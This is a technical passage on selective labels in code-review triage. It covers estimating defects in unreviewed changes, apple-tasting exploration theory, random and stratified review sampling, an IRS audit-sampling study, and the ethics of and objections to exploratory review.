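This is the correct answer, and the team reached it without reading any of the 8,000 changes. But any error in the total carries over in full to the estimate for unread code. If the team believed the total was 312, which is 20% too high, it would expect 212 defects in that code, which is 33% too many.

The total also doesn't show where the defects are. It would be 160 whether the defects were spread evenly or 80 of them were in 1,000 configuration changes, giving those changes a defect rate of 8%.

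Health agencies count cancers across whole populations, but few software teams have a comparable count of defects. A team could use a total from before triage, when it read every change, but that total would become outdated. If AI agents later raised the defect rate outside payments to 8%, the true total would be 740. A model held to the old total would still predict a rate of 2.0% there, so the constraint would help keep the model underestimating the risk.

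### Treating agreement as evidence

When experts almost always pass a certain kind of case, they may know that it is safe. De-Arteaga and colleagues use this idea to fill in missing labels where overlap fails. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are recorded for every case. If a case's predicted chance of selection is below a small limit, such as 5%, they use the experts' decision as its label, which in code review would be "clean". They then weight the remaining labelled cases by 1/e(X). This weighting still requires labels to be missing at random.

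They tested this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and the outcome was whether a child was placed outside the home within two years. On the real data, the added labels made little difference to overall accuracy, because staff dismissed few calls consistently enough for the method to label them. The method worked much better on partly artificial data, but the researchers had built the staff's correctness into those data by making every call harmless unless staff were very likely to investigate it.

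Agreement among engineers is weaker evidence when they share a source of error. Suppose each of five engineers has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a kind of change to be safe. If they judge independently, all five will be wrong 0.03% of the time. If they all follow one team guideline that has a 20% chance of being wrong, they will all be wrong 20% of the time. For example, engineers might agree that configuration changes are harmless because nobody has found a defect in one, when the reason is that nobody reads them.

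*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* addresses the related problem that records usually contain only one expert's decision per case, so apparent agreement may come from a single person who handles all cases of that kind. The method calculates how much each prediction would shift if one expert's decisions counted slightly more, and keeps only predictions that don't depend heavily on a few people. This can show that many experts agree, but according to the paper, they may share mistaken beliefs or biases, which the recorded data alone can't rule out.

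Strict triage doesn't provide even this kind of agreement, because a single threshold excludes all 8,000 changes outside payments. Treating that exclusion as a consensus would mean labeling them all clean.

### Training for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that needs only the analyst's lower limit l and upper limit u for the probability that each unlabelled case is positive. Training then uses the ordinary loss for labelled cases and a worst-case loss for the others.

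For an unread change, let loss₁ be the loss if it is defective and loss₀ the loss if it is sound. If its probability of being defective is α, the expected loss is

loss₀ + α × Δ, where Δ = loss₁ − loss₀

This is a straight line in α, so its highest value within the limits is at l or u. The method replaces it with a smooth formula that is always above that highest value:

worst-case loss = loss₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

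The result comes with a guarantee about how far the model can be from the one that complete labels would have produced. For logistic regression, the distance between their parameters after one round of retraining is at most

(K / γ) × average over all changes of (1 − R) × (u(X) − l(X))

where K is the largest possible size of a change's feature vector and γ measures how strongly the loss function curves. In the running example, 80% of changes are unread. The average is therefore 0.8 if the limits are 0 and 1, and 0.08 if they are a tenth as far apart.

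If retraining with complete labels would converge, the robust method's model stays within a bounded distance of the stable model over many rounds. For example, if each round with complete labels at least halved the distance, the robust method would end up no further away than twice its largest one-round gap. Valdrighi and colleagues don't prove that the method settles on a single model.

Assuming that similar cases have similar probabilities narrows the limits. Suppose a defect rate can change by at most 10 percentage points per unit of distance between features. If reviewed changes of one kind have a 4% defect rate, unread changes half a unit away must have a rate between 0% and 9%. In the lending simulation, where the outcome was repayment, this assumption quickly reduced the average width of the limits for rejected applicants from 1 to about 0.1. Of all the methods tested, robust training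 produced the model closest to the one trained on complete labels, at a distance of 0.212. A method that repeatedly fills in labels and refits the model produced one further away, but in some settings its predictions were just as good.

The researchers gave the simulated lender the correct limit on how fast repayment rates change. Setting the limit 50% too high raised the distance to 0.282, while setting it 50% too low reduced the distance to 0.159 but meant the guarantee no longer applied. The loss was 0.336 in all three cases, so the differences in distance hardly affected the predictions. A real lender with a strict threshold couldn't learn this limit from accepted applicants. The researchers also estimated it from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants and got nearly twice the correct value. Using that estimate raised the distance to 0.363 but increased the loss by only 0.001.

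Very wide limits make the model's scores uninformative. With limits of 0 and 1, the worst-case loss for a predicted probability p simplifies to

−log(p) − log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 50%. A model that could score the two groups in the running example separately would give payments changes 4.0% and all other changes 50%. Limits of 0% and 10% would give the other changes 5.7%, and limits of 1% and 5% would give them 3.1%. These scores come entirely from the limits, because there are no reviews outside payments.

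With limits of 0% and 10%, the team would therefore move its 2,000 reviews from payments to other code. If the same limits applied to payments and each model trained only on the previous month, reviewers would alternate between payments and other code, as they do when the model trains on incidents alone. Alternating would at least ensure that neither went permanently unreviewed.

### When treatment erases the outcome

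Experts can also estimate outcomes directly. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, usually because doctors had withdrawn life support or another fatal complication had occurred. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive.

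The researchers trained models on the 1,068 cases with known outcomes and added a penalty for disagreeing with the experts' average estimate on the other cases. The table compares three of these models. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Model | Ranking score, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
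|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The ranking scores are almost identical, so a hospital that looked only at them would see no difference between the models. But the models that agreed more with the experts gave much less accurate probabilities for patients with known outcomes. Of those patients, 68% recovered, so predicting 68% for everyone would have earned a Brier score of 0.218, better than either model that used the experts' estimates. (Those two models also gave extra weight to known poor outcomes, which lowered their predictions further.)

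The compromise may be partly due to the models' limited inputs. The experts read case summaries, while the models had only a few basic facts, such as age, heart rhythm and motor response. These may not have been enough to separate the two groups of patients.

Shen and colleagues do not treat the experts' estimates as true outcomes. A small gap means that a model agrees with the experts, but they may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment.

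A team could ask engineers to estimate the chance that each of the 80 defects found in payments changes would have caused an incident. Those estimates would be useful if the team wanted to predict incidents, but the team should keep them separate from observed incidents and test the model on each set.

### When selection reverses a model's ranking

In the electrocardiogram study by Schubert and colleagues, a normal-looking electrocardiogram was a sign of disease among tested patients because of how patients were selected for testing. Code review can produce the same reversal, even when every available label is correct. Suppose 1% of all changes have a hidden defect that no recorded feature reveals, such as a conflict with another team's service. Another 0.5% of simple changes and 4% of complicated ones have visible defects. Reviewers read every complicated change. They read half of the simple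 changes that have a hidden defect, because the author is uneasy, and 2% of the other simple changes. About 20% of the simple changes they read are then defective, compared with 5% of the complicated ones. A model trained on these reviews would rate simple changes as four times as risky as complicated ones, although only about 1% of the unread simple changes are defective.

In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, the model's risk ranking reversed only when testing was selective and some disease cases were undetectable from the model's input. When 70% of cases were undetectable and testing strongly favoured patients with other warning signs, a model trained on tested patients scored 0.378 among untested ones, worse than chance. Weighting by the chance of a test, estimated from the model's input alone, didn't change the score. Such weights can't help a flexible model much, because they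 don't change the mix of sick and healthy patients with the same input. Weights that used the true chance of a test, including the information hidden from the model, raised the score to 0.638.

Training only on the detectable cases, without any weights, also gave 0.638. The results from real patients fit this pattern. The researchers trained one model to detect heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, which often show on an electrocardiogram. Among untested patients, the rate of serious cardiac events within 30 days rose from 2.7% in the lowest-scoring tenth to 30.5% in the highest-scoring tenth. For a model trained to detect unstable angina, which can occur without any visible sign, the rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest-scoring tenth to 5.7% in the highest.

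A review team could record whether a reviewer could see each defect in the change itself or needed outside knowledge to find it. A model that reads only the change could then train on the visible defects. Predicting the hidden ones would require other inputs, such as the author's stated doubts or data about connected services.

### Changes unlike any that reviewers have read

Suppose the team adopts a new configuration language, and the triage model passes every change written in it without review. Reweighting then has no reviewed examples in that language to weight, and imputation and selection models have to extrapolate from older code. A known total of defects can limit the number in all unread code, but it can't show which of them are in the new files. If those files are different enough from anything reviewers have read, the limits that robust training places on their defect probabilities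 widen to 0 and 1.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that an algorithm can learn nothing about a group with no labels unless someone adds assumptions. Suppose two codebases have identical review records and the same number of defects overall, but the new configuration files are all sound in one and many are defective in the other. If no defect in unread code has yet caused a traced incident, every method in the table receives the same data from both codebases and produces the same result, which must be wrong for at least one of them. The team can find out which codebase it has only by having someone read some of the new files or by waiting for them to fail in production.

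## Sending some low-risk changes to reviewers at random

The team would learn a lot about the unread changes by reading even a small share of them. But reviewers' time is limited, so reading changes with low risk scores leaves less time for those with high scores. Researchers call this a trade-off between exploration (acting to learn something new) and exploitation (acting on what one already knows).

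In the running example, suppose the 8,000 changes outside payments are 6,000 documentation and interface changes with a 0.5% defect rate and 2,000 configuration changes with a 6.5% rate. The first group contains 30 defects and the second 130, for a total of 160 defects in changes that nobody reads. Configuration changes are therefore riskier than payments changes, but the triage model gives everything outside payments the same low score.

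### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) gave this trade-off a simple mathematical form. In the version described in *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021), a taster at a packing plant looks at apples one at a time and decides which to taste. Tasting a good apple wastes it, while passing a bad one sends it to market. The taster doesn't know at the start what bad apples look like, and learns whether an apple is bad only by tasting it.

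Applied to code review, each round has three steps:

1. A change arrives, and the learner (here, the triage system) sees its features.
2. The learner sends the change to a reviewer or lets it merge.
3. If a reviewer reads the change, the learner finds out whether it was defective. Otherwise it finds out nothing.

The learner makes a mistake whenever it sends a sound change to a reviewer or lets a defective one through without review. The theory assumes that reviewers never miss a defect.

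In the later journal version, *Apple Tasting* (2000), Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert a learner that needs every label into one that can manage with labels for reviewed items only. Suppose that, with every label available, the original learner would make at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses. Over T changes, the converted learner makes an expected number of mistakes of at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

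The team can achieve this by following the original learner's advice but also reviewing, with a small probability p, each change that the learner would pass. These extra reviews waste at most pT reviews on average. It takes an average of 1/p misses to catch one, and the learner corrects itself after each miss it catches, so the team can expect at most M₋/p misses. The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), which gives the formula.

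With 10,000 changes and a learner that needs four observed misses to correct itself, p is 2%. The random reviews then waste at most 200 reviews, and at most 200 defective changes merge before the learner corrects itself. With a million changes, p falls to 0.2% and the combined maximum rises from 400 to 4,000, which is a tenfold increase for a hundred times as many changes.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in another paper called *Apple Tasting*, worked out how fast mistakes must grow when at least one of the rules available to the learner is always right. Over T rounds, the expected number of mistakes can only stay below a constant, grow as √T, or grow in proportion to T, in which case the learner never improves.

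One-sided feedback can change which of these rates applies to a problem. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of change and only one is defective. A learner that saw every label would make only one mistake, because it could pass everything until the defective kind appeared and then remember it. If the learner sees labels only for reviewed changes, it has to search for that kind, and its mistakes can grow as √T. If instead every kind but one is defective, the same learner can review everything until the sound kind appears, making only one mistake. One-sided feedback therefore adds the most mistakes when defects are rare, as they usually are in code.

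Helmbold and colleagues had left open what happens when labels are noisy, so that no rule is always right. Raman and colleagues settled the question by measuring regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best single rule in hindsight. In the worst case, the best achievable expected regret is between

√(L × T / 8) and 3√(L × T × log T)

where L, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes that an adversary could force on the best deterministic learner if it saw every label and some rule was always right. Even if L is 1, the range for 10,000 changes is 35 to about 910. A team that reviewed nothing at all would make only 260 mistakes in the running example, so the upper limit promises it nothing useful about a single month. The formula is more informative about the long run, in which regret per change shrinks towards zero.

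These results also treat a wasted review as being as bad as a missed defect. By that standard the team should never review anything, because every kind of change in the example is more likely to be sound than defective. Grant and Leslie let the two losses differ. If a review counts as a loss of 1 whatever it finds, and a missed defect as a loss of 40, a review is worthwhile when the chance of a defect exceeds 1/40, or 2.5%. A team that knew the true rates would then review payments and configuration changes and pass the rest.

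### Why fixed thresholds can get stuck

The learner in the apple-tasting rule above sometimes reviews changes that it expects to be sound, whereas a triage model with a fixed threshold never does. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus et al., 2019) analyses what happens when an organisation repeatedly uses such thresholds and retrains its model on the resulting labels.

They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical bank that profits from a group of borrowers if at least 70% of them repay. The bank starts cautiously by lending only to people whose credit scores exceed a cutoff. It then fits a model to their repayments and lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%. In simulations with 10,000 people, starting cutoffs of 650 or more produced models that were essentially useless for lending decisions, and more data of the same kind would not have helped.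 Lower starting cutoffs could produce nearly optimal decisions.

Starting with a low threshold doesn't always solve the problem, because any fixed threshold rejects some people. Kilbertus and colleagues call an update non-exploring if the new rule rejects everyone the old rule rejected. They prove that if a bank starts out too strict, its chance of ever reaching the best rule is no greater than the sum of the chances that each update explores. If the bank updates its rule monthly and each update has a 1% chance of exploring, it has at most a 12% chance of finding the best rule within a year.

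The argument also applies to a team that starts by reviewing too little. The best rule in the running example may well be a fixed one, such as "review payments and configuration". But a team that reviews only payments at first, and trains only on its reviews, has no evidence that it should add configuration.

Kilbertus and colleagues propose an exploring policy, which gives every kind of case some chance of a label. The organisation weights each observed outcome by one over the probability that its case would be labelled, as in the inverse-probability estimate. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data from any such policy are enough, in principle, to get arbitrarily close to the best rule. The proof requires labels to be missing at random given the recorded features, and it doesn't establish how much data the organisation would need.

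Only some of the policy's decisions need to be random. Kilbertus and colleagues note that refusing loans at random to people who will probably repay would be wasteful, so a bank could lend to all of them and randomise only among the rest. A review team can likewise read every change that its model flags and a random sample of the others.

### Whether the choice has to be random

Almost all the early apple-tasting algorithms relied on random choices, and for decades nobody knew whether this was necessary. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) showed that when some rule is always right, a deterministic algorithm can learn any class of rules that a randomised one can. Its number of mistakes grows no faster than √(L × T × log T), up to a constant. For some classes this is worse than the best randomised result by a factor of √log T, which is about 3 for 10,000 changes. When labels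 are noisy, deterministic learners can do much worse than that.

In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose the order in which it considers items, as a company does when it picks candidates to interview from a pile of applications. A team with a backlog of changes could do the same. When some rule is always right, the number of mistakes can now grow at four possible rates instead of three, because some classes of rules need more than a constant number of mistakes but no more than the logarithm of the number of items. In most cases, deterministic strategies do essentially as well as random ones.

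These results don't justify a fixed threshold. A deterministic learner still has to send reviewers some changes that it predicts are sound, but it chooses them by a rule instead of at random. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly note that an exploring policy could use a schedule, such as accepting every nth case.

The better reason for a review team to randomise is that the team wants estimates as well as good routing. Choosing changes by a computer's random draw guarantees that labels are missing at random, but a fixed schedule, such as reviewing every 40th change, requires an extra assumption about the order in which changes arrive. Suppose an AI agent submits its work in batches of 40 and always puts the configuration edit last. A reviewer following that schedule might see only configuration edits, or none. Authors can also predict which changes a schedule will select.

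### Rules for choosing what to read

The simplest rule gives every unflagged change the same chance of review. If the team can review 200 of the 8,000 changes outside payments, that chance is 2.5%, and each finding counts 40 times in the estimated total. The rule works even if the model's scores are worthless.

Reviewing a uniform sample also adds to what the team learns from production. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) analyses learning from labels that arrive late or never. If a share q of n labels arrives in time, getting B more labels immediately for randomly chosen examples raises the effective sample size from nq to nq + B. With 8,000 changes, 1% of labels arriving in time and 200 random reviews, the effective sample size rises from 80 to 280. But three-quarters of those reviews would go to documentation and interface changes, which are nearly all sound.

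A team can instead let the chance of review rise with the risk score. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies this rule for insurers, who confirm fraud only in the claims they investigate. It compares the rule with the usual practice of always investigating the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud.

In their simulation, each claim had two features between 0 and 1, and each feature raised the chance of fraud with a true weight of 1. The usual practice always picked a claim with both features at their maximum. The insurer could learn only the sum of the weights from such claims, so it couldn't tell weights of 1 and 1 from weights of 2 and 0. After 1,000 investigations, its estimates had settled on wrong values. When the insurer instead picked claims at random in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud, its estimates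 settled around the true weights. Revelas and colleagues don't prove that this always works and leave the proof to later research.

Their model had the right mathematical form, but a model with a blind spot may not. Suppose the triage model scored documentation and interface changes at 0.3% and configuration changes at 0.1%. Sampling in proportion to the score would give configuration changes only 20 of the 200 reviews, and reviewers would find about one defect in them. The estimate would still be right on average, but each configuration defect found would count as 100, so the total would vary widely from month to month. Giving every change a minimum chance of review limits this variation. If the team assigned half of the 200 reviews to a uniform sample and half in proportion to the score, configuration changes would get 35.

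The team can avoid relying on the score by setting a separate sampling rate for each area of code, such as documentation and configuration. This method, called stratified sampling, guarantees a minimum number of reviews in areas that a uniform sample might mostly miss, and it lets the team review more changes in areas where a mistake would do more harm. But the sample can still miss a dangerous kind of change in a large, mostly safe area, so the team has to choose the areas carefully.

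Another option is to review the changes with the least certain predictions. HumLa learned more from such changes but would have sent developers more false alarms. This rule also skips changes for which the model's prediction is confident but wrong. To estimate severe errors, *Hidden Tails* prioritised cases whose labels could greatly alter the estimate, which can include cases with confident predictions.

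A learner using Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over the possible defect rates, draws one rate from it, and acts as if that rate were true. Grant and Leslie proved that, for apple tasting with d features and a logistic model, the method's expected regret over T decisions is at most a constant times √(d × T × log T). In their simulations, practical approximations of Thompson sampling beat competing methods.

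Thompson sampling quickly cuts back reviews in an area where reviewers find no defects. Suppose the team starts by considering every defect rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, and reviews a change if the drawn rate exceeds 2.5%. After n reviews that find no defects, the chance of reviewing the next change is 0.975 to the power n + 1, which is 59% after 20 reviews, 8% after 100 and 0.6% after 200. This is sensible if defect rates never change, but the team will be slow to notice if the area later becomes dangerous.

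Revelas and colleagues found a related weakness in Thompson sampling when they compared it with their own rule. They divided claims into 50 groups and simulated 1,000 investigations. Thompson sampling soon learned the fraud rates of the riskiest groups but had difficulty learning those of the safest groups, because it rarely chose them. The comparison gave their own rule an advantage, because it used a single model for all claims while Thompson sampling treated each group separately. Still, a triage team most needs to check the rates of the groups that appear safe.

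The table shows whether a team can still use the inverse-probability estimate under each rule.

| How the team chooses unflagged changes | Is the estimate valid? |
|---|---|
| Uniform random share | Yes |
| Chance rises with the score but never reaches zero | Yes, if the team logs each probability |
| Separate random sample in each code area | Yes, if every area gets some reviews |
| Only the changes with the most uncertain predictions | No, because the rest have no chance of review |
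| Thompson sampling | Yes, if the team can calculate and log each probability and keeps it above a minimum |

When a team adjusts its sampling probabilities based on earlier findings, a simple average of the findings can be biased even if every review is honest. If an area happens to produce no findings at first, the team reviews less of it, and the misleadingly low estimate can persist. Weighting each finding by one over the change's selection probability at the time of the draw removes this bias.

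### Spending 200 reviews

Suppose the team can't get more reviewer time, so it moves 200 of its 2,000 monthly reviews from payments to the other two groups. At 4 findings per 100 reviews, it gives up 8 findings in payments. What it gains depends on how it divides the 200 reviews between those two groups.

If reviewers read every change outside payments, they would find 128 defects: 24 in documentation and interface changes and 104 in configuration changes. The last column of the table shows the typical error (the standard deviation) in an estimate of that total from one month of random reviews.

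| Documentation and interface reviews | Configuration reviews | Expected findings | Typical error in the estimate of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (uniform sample) | 50 | 3.2 | 70 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.6 | 57 |
| 50 | 150 | 8.0 | 64 |
| 0 | 200 | 10.4 | No valid estimate |

With a uniform sample, the team finds about 3 defects, so it loses about 5 findings a month. With 50 reviews in the first group and 150 in the second, it finds about 8 and loses none. Splitting the reviews equally finds fewer defects but gives the most precise estimate of the three. Reviewing only configuration changes finds the most defects, but the team learns nothing about the other 6,000 changes.

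The team can't know at the start that configuration should get 150 reviews. It could begin by dividing the reviews equally and adjust the rates as findings come in.

If the team learned the true pattern, it could use all 2,000 reviews on configuration changes and find 104 defects a month instead of 80. But then nobody would be reviewing payments changes, so the team should keep sampling them. With 1,800 reviews on configuration and 200 on payments, it would still find about 102 defects a month.

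One month of random reviews may not be enough to justify such a move. A uniform sample would include about 50 configuration changes, and in one month out of 14 reviewers would find no defects in them. Even with 150, reviewers would have about a one-in-three chance of finding six defects or fewer, which would make configuration look no riskier than payments. The team would need about 2,300 configuration reviews, or 15 months at 150 a month, to have an 80% chance of showing the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

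A month is still enough to show that the model is badly wrong about configuration changes. In the pooled labels, the defect rate outside payments is 0.2%. If configuration changes had that rate, 150 reviews would find three or more defects less than 1% of the time. At the real rate, they do so in 98% of months. The team could therefore start reviewing more configuration changes long before it could tell whether they are riskier than payments changes.

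### Tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has faced this problem for years. It audits suspicious returns to collect unpaid tax, but it also has to estimate how much tax people underpay overall. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the agency's two separate programmes. One selects returns by risk, and the other examines a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, drawn separately from groups defined by income and tax credits. The IRS uses only the random sample to estimate individual underreporting and to fit one of its main risk models, so its risk-based audits don't feed back into that model.

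Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, tested whether a single programme could do both jobs. They used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for the whole population, because the outcome of each was known. Each simulated year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. In the first two years, all the audits were random.

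A greedy method always picked the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. A second method, called epsilon-greedy, did the same but chose a fixed share of audits at random. The researchers' own method, adaptive bin sampling, works in four steps:

1. A model predicts the underpayment on each return.
2. The method sorts returns into bins with similar predictions.
3. It draws a bin at random, favouring those with higher predictions, and then picks a return at random within the bin.
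4. It weights each audited return by one over its probability of selection to estimate the total for everyone.

The team running the programme can adjust how strongly the draw favours risky bins and set a minimum probability for each bin. In the table, bias is the average error of the estimate as a share of the true figure, and spread is how much the estimate varied across 20 runs on different subsets of the data.

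| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, most revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
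| All audits random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Exploration cost little revenue. The confidence intervals overlap for all the methods except fully random auditing, and even the gap between greedy selection and the steadier version of adaptive bins is only 7%. But greedy selection's estimate was consistently wrong by about a sixth, and choosing a tenth of audits at random reduced that bias by more than half.

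Henderson and colleagues prefer adaptive bins because public agencies often need estimates that are unbiased by design. That method isn't the obvious choice for a software team, because the biased estimates in this test were usually closer to the truth. Combining the bias and spread in the table gives a typical total error of about 10% for epsilon-greedy with a model, 19% for greedy selection and 25% for the steadier version of adaptive bins. But the researchers could calculate the bias only because they knew the outcome of every return. A team without that information can't tell whether its own model is off by 6% or 60%, though it can work out the spread of an unbiased estimate.

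The strong revenue from greedy selection is also less reassuring for code review than it looks. The two years of random selection gave it a good start. Tax returns also vary a lot from year to year and the model made many errors, so greedy selection ended up auditing a fairly wide range of people. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population. In the running example there is none, because the model never sends a configuration change to a reviewer.

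They also tested a method that favours returns with uncertain predictions. It selected more people with high incomes for audit but found no more unpaid tax than greedy selection. Predictions for high incomes vary more, and the method couldn't distinguish returns that were hard to predict from returns for which it had too little data. A review team using this method could likewise waste time on large changes whose outcomes stay unpredictable no matter how many of them reviewers read.

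### Who bears the cost of exploring

A court or a bank has to accept a risk in order to explore, as Stripe did when it let suspect payments through. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unethical to release defendants by a coin flip, and say that even milder random policies in criminal justice need a wider discussion about ethics.

Random code review adds scrutiny to changes that would otherwise have merged unread, and the main drawback for their authors is delay. Of the randomly selected documentation and interface changes, 199 in 200 are sound, so their authors wait for a review that finds no problem. Taxpayers have a stronger complaint about needless audits. Henderson and colleagues note that auditing someone who paid the right tax can seem unfair and may make that person less compliant later, which is one reason they track how many audits find almost nothing.

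But exploration adds scrutiny only if the random reviews are extra. When the team moves 200 reviews away from payments, 200 payments changes go unreviewed. Those changes contain 10 defects, and reviewers would have caught 8 of them. Those 8 defects harm customers whose payments fail, and these customers have no say in the experiment.

The one scientific use of withdrawing review is to measure how many incidents it prevents in risky code, which random reviews of safe-looking code can't show. A team would have to leave some risky changes unread and compare their incidents with those of reviewed changes. The 200 payments changes could serve as the unread group if a computer picked them at random. Over a year, the 2,400 unread changes would cause about 12 traced incidents, compared with two or three if reviewers had read them. The result would be informative, but the team would have caused most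 of those incidents by choosing to skip review. A company might accept that for a form that occasionally shows the wrong date, but it would be much harder to justify for code that moves customers' money.

For low-risk changes, a team can get similar information without removing any protection. It can let a random sample merge as usual, watch for incidents during the normal waiting period, and then ask reviewers to read the sample. It would learn which changes were defective and which had caused an incident, so it could estimate the share of defects that lead to a traced incident. Delayed reviews don't make authors wait. They don't stop defects from reaching production either, but those changes would have merged unread anyway, and reviewers can still get the defects fixed.

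### Objections from reviewers and authors

Reviewers may say they have no time to read code that is probably fine. In the running example, the team loses about 5 findings a month by reviewing a uniform sample, or 72 over 15 months. If the sample leads the team to move its reviews to configuration, it gains 24 findings a month and makes up the loss in three months. If every unread area is safe, the team never makes up the loss, but it has better reason to merge those changes without review. A team can also reduce the number of random reviews after several months in which they find little, as long as it doesn't stop them completely.

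Rare defects are a more serious problem. At 50 reviews a month, reviewers would find a defect in documentation and interface changes about once every five months. If they found none in a year, the rate of findable defects could still plausibly be as high as 0.5%. If one change in 10,000 contained a catastrophic security hole, 200 random reviews a month would include such a change only about once in four years. Random review can therefore show that a kind of change is not often defective, but it can't show that there are no catastrophic defects. The team would need other checks for those, such as specialist reviews of sensitive code.

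Careless reading of sampled changes could also mislead the team. Suppose reviewers find only 40% of the defects in configuration changes instead of 80%. The 150 reviews would then produce about 4 findings, a rate of 2.6%, and configuration would look safer than payments. The team can make this less likely by not telling reviewers whether a change was chosen by the model or at random, though reviewers may still guess if configuration changes are new to their queues. A more direct check is to plant known defects in a few sampled changes, count how many of the defects reviewers catch, and remove all of them before merging. A second reviewer could also reread part of the sample without seeing the first reviewer's comments.

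Programmers may adapt to the routing rule. Valdrighi and colleagues describe loan applicants who alter their recorded features to get approved without becoming any more likely to repay. If programmers know that fewer than 1% of documentation changes get a reviewer, some may slip small code edits into them to avoid waiting. Random reviews would catch some of these edits, but at such a low rate it could take months. A higher minimum rate would make this riskier for programmers, and the team can automatically classify each change by the files it touches instead of relying on the programmer's description.

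The draw also has to be hard for authors to predict or repeat. An author who knows that every 40th change gets a reviewer can time a submission to avoid review. Agarwal and colleagues derive each draw from an identifier, which lets engineers reproduce it, but an author who could resubmit a change under a new identifier could keep trying until it avoided review. Using a secret key in the calculation and keeping the original draw when someone resubmits the same work would prevent this.
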